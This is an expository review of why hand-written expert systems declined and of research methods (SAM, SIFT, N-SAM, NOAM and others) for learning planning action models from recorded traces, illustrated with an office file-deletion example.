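*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) traced by telephone a subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and recorded what had happened to each. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse, while about a third were still thriving. Gill concluded that so many systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, rather than because of technical or economic failure: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or priorities changed.

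Two of those four causes, losing the developers and failing to arrange maintenance, are also upkeep problems. Gill's findings therefore suggest that the systems once worked, but they may still have been too hard to maintain.

At Mary Kay Cosmetics, the two kinds of cause were hard to separate. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes a program that chose packaging for the company's products. Graduate students built the production version for $11,000. It had just over 40 rules, although one member of the packaging team had expected to need about 500. It cut about four weeks from a process that had taken six or more, and nobody reported a flawed package. But when the team needed new rules, the company had trained nobody to add them and had lost touch with the university and the software supplier. The manager who had championed the program had also left. The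 team went back to its old way of working. A few days of a trained person's time might have saved the program, but no one in authority was willing to pay for it.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that Digital almost cancelled even R1, later called XCON, three times, because the name "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. In *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1996), O'Keefe and Preece add that a system needs a growing business around it. They write that everyone remembers XCON because the VAX computers it configured sold well, but no one can name the programs that configured computers since discontinued.

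Other surveys disagree about how far the decline went. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use. Authors tend to publish successes and seldom report later that a system was abandoned, so this figure is poor evidence of how long the systems lasted. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed organizations in the UK and found that they used expert systems very little, and often in routine roles. Looking back on 1989, the trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies* distinguished the companies that used expert systems, whose confidence had grown steadily for three years, from the vendors that sold the tools. Part of what people remember as the failure of expert systems was a collapse in the business of selling them. Many vendors failed or had to reorganize, and according to Gill, the market was only about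 a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted.

### Getting knowledge out of experts

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of the field, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building expert systems. The developers of MYCIN and R1 spent years getting rules from specialists, one case at a time. But the Mary Kay program shows that this work can take little effort when the task is narrow.

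A broader subject costs far more to encode. In 2002, three teams of specialists in Project Halo tried to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook well enough for a program to answer exam questions on them. *Knowledge Representation in Practice*, a set of slides about the project, puts the cost at around $10,000 per page for each team, or roughly $700,000 per team. The programs did much better than expected. Most of their failures came from modelling errors by contractors who did not know enough chemistry, even though the textbook already contained the knowledge. Progress was therefore limited partly by a shortage of people who understood both the subject and the notation.

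Often no single expert can supply all the knowledge a model needs. Bobrow and colleagues describe Pride, a program that helped Xerox's engineers design the paper paths inside copiers. Some engineers specialized in rollers and others in belts. Some could produce a plausible design but could not analyse it, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. The developers assumed that some knowledge would always be missing and built Pride as an assistant that applied the constraints it had and prompted the engineer for help when it could not continue.

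The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years from 1986 observing knowledge engineers in AI laboratories. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she reported that they treated knowledge as something explicit and stable that they could extract from an expert's head. They usually interviewed one expert and seldom watched that person at work. Their rules therefore left out what experts did without noticing, what they relied on colleagues for, and what everyone in a particular workplace took for granted. Forsythe found that when the engineers described their own jobs, they similarly counted writing programs as real work but tended to leave out the meetings and messages that filled much of their day.

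In the office example, a knowledge engineer might ask the records manager for the rules about deleting files and get a correct list. A week of watching might show that the manager also asks the legal department whether anything is going on before any large clear-out. The manager might never have thought of this as a rule. Forsythe closely observed a small number of laboratories, but she did not compare systems built after interviews with systems built after observation. Her evidence makes it credible that interviews miss such rules, but it doesn't measure how many failures the omissions caused.

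### Upkeep without a final version

XCON's maintainers changed about half their rules every year because the products changed. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, argues that a rule base may never stabilize even when its subject stays the same. He cites a project by Compton and colleagues in which there was always another important addition to make. Experts state a rule with particular cases in mind, and a new case exposes a condition they had not mentioned. Menzies also points out that tools for maintaining a rule base contain knowledge that someone has to maintain. The Remote Agent's testers, for example, had to maintain their test cases.

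Some systems were worth their high upkeep. Before R1, Digital had tried three times to automate configuration with ordinary programming and failed each time. Bobrow and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of seeing how the pieces of those programs interacted and of changing them as people learned more. They judged XCON's maintenance expensive but well worth the money. Owners abandoned systems when the benefits were smaller or when they had not planned for the upkeep.

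### Did Cyc cure brittleness?

According to Bobrow and colleagues, an expert system's rules often leave out the limits of the knowledge they contain, so the program applies them to strange cases with the same confidence as to ordinary ones. A human specialist usually notices when a case is strange, but MYCIN accepted a sample of amniotic fluid from a man because no rule connected the type of sample to the patient's sex. Some programs reasoned from first principles. Sophie, for example, diagnosed faults in devices from a model of how they worked. But these programs were usually too slow for large practical problems.

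Douglas Lenat thought AI systems lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project to write it down. Cyc was meant to contain the facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found common-sense facts. They took sentences such as one about a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet" and asked what a reader must know to see that the head is the horse's. In this case, the reader must know that horses have heads and barns do not. The staff then generalized the first fact to animals and added that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it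 with another animal. Almost every such statement has exceptions, so Cyc treats it as true by default and attaches it to contexts in which it holds. For instance, people can usually see each other's noses, but not in total darkness.

Lenat planned to write about a million of these statements by hand. Cyc would then be able to learn more by reading and by machine learning, beginning in the mid-1990s. By 1995 the project had its million statements, after about 100 person-years of work, and Lenat had very high hopes for the next ten years.

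The effort later reached 2,000 person-years, and Liu, in *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, puts the number of rules at 30 million. A simple calculation tests the forecast:

| | Statements | Person-years | Statements per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| By 2023 | 30 million | 2,000 | 15,000 |

Output per person rose by about half. It should have risen many times over if having a large stock of knowledge made it much easier to add more. The counts are rough, and Lenat called the number of statements a red herring, since one general rule can replace millions of specific ones. But Lenat and Marcus confirm that people were still writing the statements by hand in 2023. Hiring more people did not speed up the work either, because larger teams generally got less done in total.

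General reasoning in Cyc is also extremely slow, because the system is large and its language can express almost anything a person can say. Its developers added over 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem, and kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. They eventually switched the prover off after noticing that more than a million consecutive calls to it had run out of time. Cyc can still print every step of an argument and the origin of each fact, which is what an auditor wants, but it may fail to reach conclusions that follow from its knowledge.

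Long arguments from default rules are also fragile. Lenat and Marcus mention arguments of a hundred steps and acknowledge that a long chain of usually true steps can lead to an error. If each of 100 independent steps held 99 per cent of the time, all 100 would hold only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Cyc's owner, Cycorp, published few results, so it is hard to tell whether Cyc became less brittle as it grew. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that the developers considered Cyc ready for commercial use. Liu blames secrecy and insularity for the lack of outside evidence and finds no sign of general intelligence. Cycorp was one of the three teams in the Halo project, but the slides give one rough cost for all three, so we can't tell from them whether Cyc's common-sense knowledge made the chemistry cheaper to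 encode.

Lenat was right that machines need common sense. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, maintains that we still have to get them to represent it and reason about it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) observes that developers still build such knowledge from scratch for each project. It also notes that language models perform very well on tasks that require world knowledge, though that knowledge is mostly implicit. These models have learned from text much of the common sense that Cyc's developers tried to write down, but nobody can read it line by line.

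### Learning methods and computing power

The best-known account of why learning won is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first but then holds progress back, until a general method that can use more computing power overtakes the program. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

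Sutton's account does not fit the dates when businesses gave up hand-written systems. Companies abandoned the systems in Gill's survey between 1987 and 1992, about two decades before neural networks became dominant in vision and speech. Learning was competitive in a few areas by the mid-1990s. O'Keefe and Preece mention predicting bank failures, where many people had tried rules with very mixed results and a neural network did well. For the most part, though, the success of learned systems explains why few people returned to hand-written rules after companies had given them up.

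Sutton's argument also applies only partly to world models. He names two methods that improve with computing power, learning and search, and a planner is a search program. In chess, brute computation beat human advice about good play, but the programs still searched a hand-written, exact model of the rules. R1's rules mixed facts about components with decisions about what to do next, and the bitter lesson counts against only the decisions, which a domain model is meant to leave out.

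A system can even learn the facts that people would otherwise write into its model. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, matched its predecessor at Go and chess without being given the rules. It trained a neural network to predict what mattered for its decisions. This spared its developers the work of writing a model, but it left overseers without one they could read.

### Can people write down what they know how to do?

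The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people do not act by applying rules. He and his brother Stuart later gave the example of learning to drive. A beginner changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without consulting a rule. When an interviewer presses experts for rules, they tend to recite the beginner's version. If the Dreyfuses are right, better interviews would not remove Feigenbaum's bottleneck, because experts have no rules to report.

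MYCIN is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. A blinded panel found its advice about as acceptable as that of specialists, however the specialists thought. But MYCIN and the specialists all worked from written summaries, so somebody had already examined the patients and decided what to write down. Dreyfus considered that part of the job the hardest to put into rules. Lenat and Marcus partly concede his point when they say that a language like English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

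This matters less for a planner than it seems to, because a domain model need only specify that using the opener requires a can and an opener and leaves the can open. A separate learned controller can handle the hand movements. The model does need the right predicates, and choosing them takes judgment. If nobody thought to include a predicate for a dented can, the model cannot represent that the opener will slip on one.

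Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, criticized the idea that plans control action. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with a computerized help system. The system treated each pair as following one of its plans and tracked their progress through what the copier could detect, such as a button press. It could not detect that they had misunderstood an instruction and were discussing what had gone wrong, so it sometimes kept giving instructions that no longer fitted. Suchman concluded that people use a plan as a resource, much as a canoeist studies rapids beforehand but responds to the current once in the water.

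Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that symbolic programs can also respond to circumstances, as long as they keep taking in new information. The Remote Agent did this in a limited way, comparing sensor readings with its models and requesting a new plan when the old one became unworkable. Suchman's observation still applies to monitoring an agent through a model, which can detect a departure only if the model has predicates for it and something records it.

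Rodney Brooks of MIT went further and built robots with no central model. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he described layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, that connected sensors almost directly to motors. He argued that a robot that can look at the world again at any moment does not need a stored description that may be out of date. The philosopher David Kirsh answered that this works only when the surroundings contain the cues for the right action, and that many tasks depend on things that are absent or have not happened yet.

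Deleting a file is one of those tasks. However often the agent checks the disk, it won't discover that the backup is a live mirror until the deletion has destroyed both copies. Something has to predict the result of an irreversible action before the agent takes it. With Brooks's approach, an overseer also has nothing to inspect in advance except the behaviours themselves.

### Why planning researchers neglected their models

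Planning researchers never abandoned hand-written models, but they gave little credit to the people who wrote them. In the International Planning Competition, the organizers supply the domain models and problems, and entrants compete on how well their planners solve them. This made planners comparable and interchangeable, and it drove rapid progress in search. But entrants gained nothing by checking whether a model of a delivery company, for example, was accurate. No real company used the plans, so mistakes in the model did no harm. Flaws could stay in the benchmarks for years, and researchers were still finding inconsistencies in 2026.

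The planning community set up a separate contest, the International Competition on Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling. McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017), in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning*, report that it attracted few participants compared with the main competition. In 2016, most teams relied on their own expertise and used no modelling tools except text editors. Some did not know that such tools existed, although earlier rounds of the contest had encouraged people to build them. McCluskey and colleagues conclude that planning researchers underestimate knowledge engineering.

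Besides prestige, the difficulty of measuring a model's quality probably also contributed. A program can count how many problems a planner solves, but there was no agreed measure of a good model, so someone had to judge each entry. Speed is the easiest quality to measure, and even that depends partly on the modeler. McCluskey and colleagues cite experiments in which just reordering the elements of a domain model significantly affected how fast planners ran. Researchers who measure progress by search will tend to treat this as a nuisance in the benchmark, but it also shows how much a planner's speed depends on modeling.

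The competitions help explain why people who wanted to check a domain model still had so few established methods decades after STRIPS, but not why businesses gave up expert systems, which had their own developers and conferences.

### Where hand-written models survived

After XCON, many engineering companies adopted configuration programs. O'Keefe and Preece report that these programs let a company turn a customer's order into a factory specification within hours instead of days or weeks. From 2004, a descendant of the Remote Agent's planner helped ground staff plan the daily activities of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. McCluskey and colleagues also list machine tool calibration and urban traffic control as applications. An industrial traffic project used a model with hundreds of statements about roads, junctions, traffic flows and signals.

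Business rules are harder to count because vendors stopped calling them expert systems. O'Keefe and Preece note that when two suppliers of expert-system tools merged to form Trinzic, the press release mentioned neither expert systems nor knowledge. The makers of another product, Crystal, stopped selling it as an expert-system tool and began calling it a programming language. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry insider's recollections, describes the core of the technology as what people now call a rules engine. A typical use is screening loan applications, where the rules approve or reject the obvious cases and a person decides the rest.

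In most of these areas, people made the rules that the model describes. Engineers decided which boards fit which slots and how much power an ion engine draws, and a bank decides whom it will lend to. Whoever writes the model can look up these rules or ask someone with the authority to state them. Traffic is a partial exception because nobody decides how cars move, but sensors can measure it. Medicine had neither advantage, as MYCIN's evaluators discovered. Tools for executives also did badly. O'Keefe and Preece found that people often looked for a way around a program that tried to impose its own structure on their decisions.

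Lawyers made the rule about legal holds and can state it exactly, so it is similar to the bank's lending policy. The prohibitions an overseer most wants in a model are often the easiest part to write by hand.

### What cheaper labour could change

AI systems can now do much of the work that made hand-written models expensive, which removes some, but not all, of the reasons those models lost ground.

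| Cause of decline | Work that AI could take over | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Getting knowledge from experts | Interviewing, reading manuals, writing the rules | Habits that nobody mentions, and disagreements between experts |
| Upkeep | Editing rules and tests after a recorded change | Changes that nobody records |
| Brittleness | Suggesting missing conditions and unusual cases | A list of conditions that has no natural end |
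| Management | Replacing a maintainer who leaves | Getting users to accept the system and someone to take responsibility for it |
| Skill that resists description | Learning the skill from examples | A component that nobody can read |

The first two causes are mostly about labour, and they explain much of what happened to R1, Halo and the Mary Kay program. Brittleness is partly about labour too, but 2,000 person-years of work on Cyc were apparently not enough to overcome it. Dreyfus, Suchman and Forsythe were mainly concerned with what never gets written down, however easy writing becomes.

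Making rules easier to write also shifts work to checking them. At Cyc, a person checked each statement before it went in, and for R1, a specialist had usually stated the rule. If an AI system can draft a thousand rules in an afternoon, someone still has to find the wrong ones, which takes more than 80 hours at five minutes a rule.

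## Action models learned from recorded actions

A program can learn an action model from traces rather than from an interview with the office's records manager. Traces are recorded sequences of actions, often with the states between them. They can capture habits that the manager would never think to mention, but only if something records them. The contents of the traces determine how much the program has to infer.

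| What the traces contain | In the office | What the program has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and complete states | Each deletion, with every recorded fact before and after it | Preconditions and effects |
| Actions and partial or noisy states | The same, with some facts missing or wrong | The missing or wrong facts as well |
| Actions only | `back-up(minutes)`, `delete(minutes)` | The predicates as well |
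| Images | Screenshots of the disk's folders | What each image shows, and sometimes which action came between two images |

### Keeping every precondition that no trace rules out

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, studied agents for which even one failed action is unacceptable, such as tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient. Because these agents can't learn by trial and error, they learn from traces of plans that people or other programs carried out successfully. Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if every action it allows in a state is also possible there in the real domain and leads to the state the model predicts.

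Their first method learned about `delete(minutes)` and `delete(contract)` separately. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extended it to actions with variables, so that evidence about one file counts for all files. The extended method is called SAM (Safe Action Model learning).

SAM works with literals, which are facts or their negations. It starts by assuming that every literal is a precondition of every action and that no action has any effects. It then goes through the recorded steps and applies these rules:

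- a literal that was false before the action is not a precondition
- a literal that is false after the action is not an effect
- a literal that was false before the action and true after it is an effect.

Suppose the office records the three predicates in the original model and two more, `weekday` and `recent`, which is true if someone changed the file in the past month. These five predicates give ten literals, so `delete` starts with ten preconditions, five of which negate the other five. The table shows the state just before each of four deletions.

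| Deletion | on-disk | backed-up | on-hold | recent | weekday | Preconditions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes, Monday | true | true | false | true | true | on disk, backed up, not on hold, recent, weekday |
| Invoice, Tuesday | true | true | false | false | true | on disk, backed up, not on hold, weekday |
| Agenda, Thursday | true | true | false | true | true | on disk, backed up, not on hold, weekday |
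| Rota, Saturday | true | true | false | true | false | on disk, backed up, not on hold |

Each file is on the disk before its deletion and gone afterwards, so SAM records "not on disk" as an effect.

After the first three traces, the learned model wrongly requires deletions to happen on a weekday. If the manager asks the agent to clear space on a Saturday, the planner finds no plan. Three deletions on randomly chosen days would all fall on weekdays, and so produce this error, about 36 per cent of the time ((5/7)³ ≈ 0.36). The Saturday trace removes the requirement, but it has to come from a person or another program, because an agent that uses the learned model would never delete anything on a Saturday.

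The final model matches the hand-written one except that it also requires the file to be on the disk, which does no harm.

SAM's model is safe because it keeps every precondition that no trace has ruled out. A true precondition held before every successful deletion, so SAM never removes it, though it may also keep conditions that aren't required. These extra conditions prevent errors from effects that SAM has not seen. Suppose that deleting a file also closes it, but every file in the traces was already closed. SAM misses this effect but keeps "closed" as a precondition. It therefore allows `delete` only when the file is already closed, and correctly predicts that the file will be closed afterwards.

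A less cautious learner could allow weekend deletions after three weekday traces, but its model might be wrong, since the same traces could come from an office that locks its disk at weekends. Stern and Juba's method gives the most permissive model that is provably safe given the traces, and Juba and colleagues show that SAM keeps this property. They contrast it with methods that only require a model to be consistent with the traces. A model with correct effects and no preconditions is consistent with every successful trace, but plans made with it can fail.

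SAM's guarantee also requires that an action's parameters always stand for different objects. If the only recorded use of a two-parameter action has the same file for both parameters, the trace cannot show which parameter an effect belongs to. Juba and colleagues give an extended version of SAM that limits the use of such an action until other traces show which parameter is involved.

### How many traces are enough

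SAM's model is safe even with no traces, because it then contains no actions. It takes more traces to make the model useful. Juba and colleagues prove that m traces are enough if

m ≥ (1/ε) × (2K ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model can then solve all but a fraction ε of new problems. K is the number of ways the predicates can apply to the actions' parameters. In the office, each of the five predicates applies to each of the two actions in one way, so K is 10. If ε and δ are both 5 per cent, 500 traces are enough.

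In the proof, a model is bad if it would block at least a share ε of the traces that people might record. The probability that m independent traces all fit a particular bad model is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). For each of the K combinations, the preconditions can include the fact, its negation or neither, and so can the effects. This makes 3²ᴷ possible models, or about 3.5 billion for the office. The probability that at least one bad model fits all m traces is therefore at most 3²ᴷ × e^(−εm), and the formula gives the m that brings this bound down to δ.

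The formula does not include the number of files. Stern and Juba's earlier bound did, because their method learned about each file separately. For an office with 100 files and the same five predicates, their bound is about 2.3 million traces.

In experiments, SAM needed far fewer traces than the bound. Juba and colleagues tested it on 12 domains from planning competitions, and it recovered the correct model from one trace in 11 of them and from two in the other. On the largest problem in which robots paint a floor, it needed 16 recorded steps, while FAMA, an earlier method with no safety guarantee, needed 52. But the experimenters stopped as soon as the learned model matched the correct one, which requires already having the correct model. The domain writers had also chosen predicates to suit the actions, so there were few irrelevant facts like the day of the week.

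The bound assumes that new problems resemble those that produced the traces. If one deletion in a thousand happens at a weekend, 500 traces will include no weekend deletions about 61 per cent of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). A model learned from such traces may never allow weekend deletions, yet still solve 95 per cent of problems, as the bound requires.

### When nobody records the holds

Now suppose the office's records omit holds. From the same four traces, SAM learns that a file must be on the disk and backed up before deletion. If someone asks to have the contract removed from the disk, the planner returns `back-up(contract)`, `delete(contract)`, the same bad plan the shortened model produced in the first section.

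SAM's proof assumes that the traces show the complete state. Here "not on hold" was never on the list of possible preconditions, so the argument that SAM never removes a true precondition does not cover it. The learned model is unsafe relative to the office's full model, and another 500 traces would not help.

The disk would carry out this plan without an error, so no failure would reveal the missing predicate. SAM guarantees that actions will work, but they may still be actions that nobody has permitted.

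Recording the holds helps only as long as everyone respects them. SAM keeps "not on hold" as a precondition for deleting a file as long as no trace includes the deletion of a file on hold. If an employee deletes one by mistake, even once, SAM removes the precondition and never restores it. Someone who knows the rule would have to remove such violations from the traces before learning, or add the prohibition to the learned model afterwards.

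### Learning from actions alone

Many logs list only actions. The LOCM family of programs, developed by Cresswell, McCluskey and others, learns from such logs by looking at consecutive actions that involve the same object. If people often drop a parcel after picking it up but never pick it up twice in a row, then picking it up must change something about the parcel, and dropping it must undo that change.

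LOCM is fast but has no guarantee, and *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2025) gives a small example on which it fails. In office terms, suppose that destroying a document requires and uses up two signatures, one from a manager and one from a lawyer, and that someone has to submit a new request before each signature. LOCM would learn only one of the signature requirements, because one is enough to explain why nobody can destroy two documents in a row.

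Gösgens and colleagues' own program, SIFT, tests possible predicates one at a time. It assumes that every effect changes something, so no action makes a fact true when it is true already. If two actions affect the same fact and nothing in between affects it, one of them must make it true and the other must make it false. Consider this trace of a delivery robot:

```
pick(parcel, A)   move(A, B)   drop(parcel, B)   pick(parcel, B)
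```

One hypothesis is that only `pick` and `drop` change some fact about the parcel. The relevant actions are then `pick`, `drop`, `pick`. This sequence is consistent if `pick` makes the fact true and `drop` makes it false, so SIFT keeps the predicate, which a person might call "held". Another hypothesis is that only `pick` changes the fact. The relevant actions are then two picks in a row, and `pick` would have to make the fact both true and false, so SIFT rejects this hypothesis.

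SIFT runs this test on every possible predicate and builds the model from those that pass. Each test is fast, and SIFT reduces the number of tests by inferring object types from the traces. For a robot that carries balls between rooms, this cuts the number of possible two-place predicates from 16,383 to 12. SIFT then finds preconditions much as SAM does, by keeping every fact that had the same value each time the action occurred.

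Gösgens and colleagues prove that some finite set of traces is always enough to learn a model equivalent to the true one, as long as the traces also mark which of their states are identical. Equivalent models allow the same sequences of actions. However, there may be no general way to tell whether a particular set of traces is enough.

SIFT was tested on 14 standard domains or variants of them, with five random traces for each. The tests checked whether the learned model accepted action sequences that work in larger problems and rejected those that do not. The learned model passed every test in 12 domains. The traces had between 25 and 800 actions, roughly the shortest lengths that gave perfect results. With only one trace of the same length, the average pass rate in these domains ranged from 36 to 100 per cent.

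The other two domains were Grid, where a robot unlocks cells with keys, and Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes. SIFT passed none of the tests in Grid and 4 per cent in Sokoban, even with traces of 10,000 actions. Random actions in these domains soon lead to dead ends, so most of a trace adds little new information. In Sokoban, an average of 126 predicates passed the test, compared with three when the traces were informative enough. SIFT learned both domains perfectly once the traces branched from shared states and marked which states were identical.

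The predicates that SIFT invents have no names. Each is just a list of the actions that make it true or false, and Gösgens and colleagues supplied descriptions such as "ball is grabbed". Many of the predicates are correct but redundant. SIFT found 26 for a sliding-tile puzzle with two changing predicates. In a domain about stacking blocks, one invented predicate is true if either of two blocks is directly on top of the other.

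SIFT would have trouble learning the office's rules about backups and holds. If the agent backs up the same file every night, the log contains two consecutive `back-up` actions on that file. The second doesn't change whether the file is backed up, but SIFT assumes that every effect changes something. It would therefore reject `backed-up` and learn a model that allows files to be deleted without a backup. It would not discover holds either, because it detects only facts that the recorded actions change, and only the lawyers can change a hold. Gösgens and colleagues treat facts that no action changes as part of each new problem's description, which someone has to supply.

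### Learning when actions omit some of their objects

Real logs may contain even less information than SIFT needs. In the trace above, `drop(parcel, B)` names the location, but a real log might leave it out because the robot can drop a parcel only where it is. Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025) showed in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* how to recover such missing objects if the traces include states. In the sliding-tile puzzle, for example, the action `up` can omit the tile because only one tile is in the right position next to the gap.

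Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) combined this idea with SIFT in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*. Their program, SIFT+, can learn from a trace containing only `move(B)`, `pick(parcel)` and `drop()`. It looks for facts that can be true of only one thing at a time. For instance, `move(B)` might make a fact true of B and false of whichever place it was true of before. This fact is the robot's location, and SIFT+ can use it to fill in where each `pick` and `drop` happened. It identifies the parcel the robot is holding in the same way, which supplies the missing object in `drop()`.

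The traces included only 55 per cent of the actions' objects on average, but SIFT+ learned correct models in all 14 domains. In each domain, the learned model correctly classified 24 valid and 24 invalid action sequences. A related program, SYNTH+, which also observes some predicates, succeeded on three tasks with less information about the actions or less regular rules. The traces again marked which states were identical, and the experimenters removed only objects that the programs could recover. The results therefore confirm that the method works when its conditions are met, but they don't show whether ordinary logs meet those conditions.

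One condition in the 2026 proof is that the system can always return to its starting state. An office without a `restore` action does not meet this condition because deletion is permanent. SIFT+ learned some domains that did not meet it either, so the condition is not always necessary. However, the guarantee does not cover irreversible actions, which are the ones an overseer would most want it to cover.

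### Numbers

SAM's rules cover only facts that are true or false. Its numerical extension, N-SAM, allows an action only when the quantities lie within the region spanned by earlier successful cases. If people have deleted files of 2 and 10 megabytes, the model allows deleting a 6-megabyte file but not an 11-megabyte one. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) limits the guarantee to learning that is free of numerical errors.

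*Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents NOAM, an agent that collects its own traces. NOAM keeps a safe model, learned with N-SAM, and an optimistic model that rules out an action only when there is evidence that the action would fail. It first tries to plan with the safe model, then with the optimistic one, and explores if both fail.

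Mordoch and colleagues scored the learned models against each domain's own model. Precision is the share of actions the learned model allows that would work, and recall is the share of workable actions that the learned model allows. After 80 training problems, the safe models had perfect precision in all nine domains, while the optimistic models had precision between 0.97 and 1.00 and recall between 0.83 and 1.00.

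| Domain | Recall of safe model | Problems solved with safe model | Problems solved with optimistic model | Problems where the optimistic model's plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 0.79 | 97% | 97% | 3% |
| Depots | 0.24 | 71% | 94% | 1% |
| Driverlog | 0.52 | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Farmland | 0.41 | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| Pogo | 0.36 | 81% | 24% | 76% |
| Rovers | 0.68 | 50% | 88% | 0% |
| Sailing | 0.73 | 71% | 63% | 17% |
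| Satellite | 0.07 | 24% | 71% | 2% |
| Sword | 0.22 | 96% | 93% | 7% |

The optimistic model for Pogo, a crafting task from the game Minecraft, had a precision of 1.00 to two decimal places, yet its plans failed on 76 per cent of the problems. Precision is an average over sampled actions, but a planner searches for any route to the goal, so an error that allows a shortcut that doesn't work can make many plans fail. Evaluations of a learned model should therefore run its plans as well as measure its precision.

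Planning with a safe model also takes more computing time. With the safe model for Driverlog, the planner ran out of time on 47 per cent of the problems, perhaps because long lists of unnecessary preconditions slow it down. In Farmland, rounding errors left the goal unmet in 4 per cent of problems, even with the safe model.

The Sword domain, also from Minecraft, has a numerical version of the weekday error. Crafting sticks adds four to the player's supply, but in training the player always had none beforehand. Both models learned that crafting sets the supply to exactly four. The safe model also required the player to have no sticks, so its prediction was correct whenever it allowed the action. The optimistic model lacked this requirement and made wrong predictions.

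### Images

An earlier program, Latplan, learned from pairs of images by encoding each image as a set of true-or-false values. People could not interpret those values, and the resulting model did not apply to problems with different objects.

*Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) presents a system that produces readable models from images without a record of which actions happened. The system uses neural networks to estimate the state in each image, the action between two images, and the probability that each fact is a precondition or effect of each action. These estimates can reinforce one another's errors. To prevent this, a solver regularly takes three or four traces and finds states, actions and rules that are logically consistent and as close as possible to the networks' estimates. The networks then train on the solver's answers.

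The experiments covered five domains, one of them drawn in two styles, with 2,000 traces for each version. The system recovered the correct action model in all six versions and identified between 81 and 100 per cent of the actions, in traces of three to nine steps. Without the solver, it still learned the correct model in two domains, logistics and the 8-puzzle.

Xi and colleagues gave the system the predicates, the actions' names and parameters, and the exact first and last state of every trace. The images were grids of handwritten characters or computer drawings, and each showed the full state. A camera in a real office would often miss part of the state, such as a legal hold that exists only in a lawyer's email.

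### Scoring a model against a reference

Most of these studies score a learned model by comparing it with a reference model, usually one written by hand for a planning competition. Xi and colleagues count the differences between the text of the two models. They also calculate an agreement score between 0 and 1 from the probabilities that the system gives to each possible precondition and effect, and report scores between 0.94 and 0.985. SIFT's tests, and the precision and recall that Mordoch and colleagues calculate, instead compare what the two models allow.

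The reference model also generates the traces, so a perfect score shows that the program has recovered the rules of a simulation, but not that those rules describe a real warehouse or office. If the reference model is missing a precondition, a program that omits it too still gets a perfect score.

A model can also score highly and still have a serious fault. The original office model has two actions and three predicates. Each predicate can appear in each action's preconditions and in its effects, so a text comparison checks 12 places. The shortened model omits the line about holds and matches the original in the other 11 places, or 92 per cent. If one file in a hundred is on hold, the shortened model would have a precision of about 99 per cent in random tests of `delete`.

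Xi and colleagues' system can also learn the right rules under the wrong names, because it treats action names as arbitrary symbols. The scoring uses whichever assignment of names fits best. In the office, `back-up` and `delete` both take a single file, so a learned model could swap them and still score zero errors. A reader who trusted the names would then mistake deleting a file for backing it up.

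### Noise, hidden facts and changing rules

SAM removes preconditions but never restores them, so one faulty record can permanently remove a real one. If a sensor wrongly reports, even once, that a successfully deleted file had no backup, SAM stops requiring backups. Juba and colleagues believe that a weaker guarantee, that the model is safe with high probability, could survive random errors if these are independent and either equally common for every fact or of known frequency. If the world is partly random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, they think no method can give the guarantee. A fact recorded as true before 99 per cent of deletions might be a precondition that the sensor sometimes misreports, or it might usually be true without being required.

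SIFT is fragile in a different way. If the log is missing a `drop` between two `pick` actions, SIFT rejects the predicate for holding a parcel. Gösgens and colleagues suggest rejecting a predicate only after several traces contradict it, but had not tested this.

Some methods can learn from traces that leave out part of the state, but Gösgens and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that these methods almost always receive the complete list of predicates. They can handle a trace that omits whether the contract is on hold, but not records that have no entry for holds at all.

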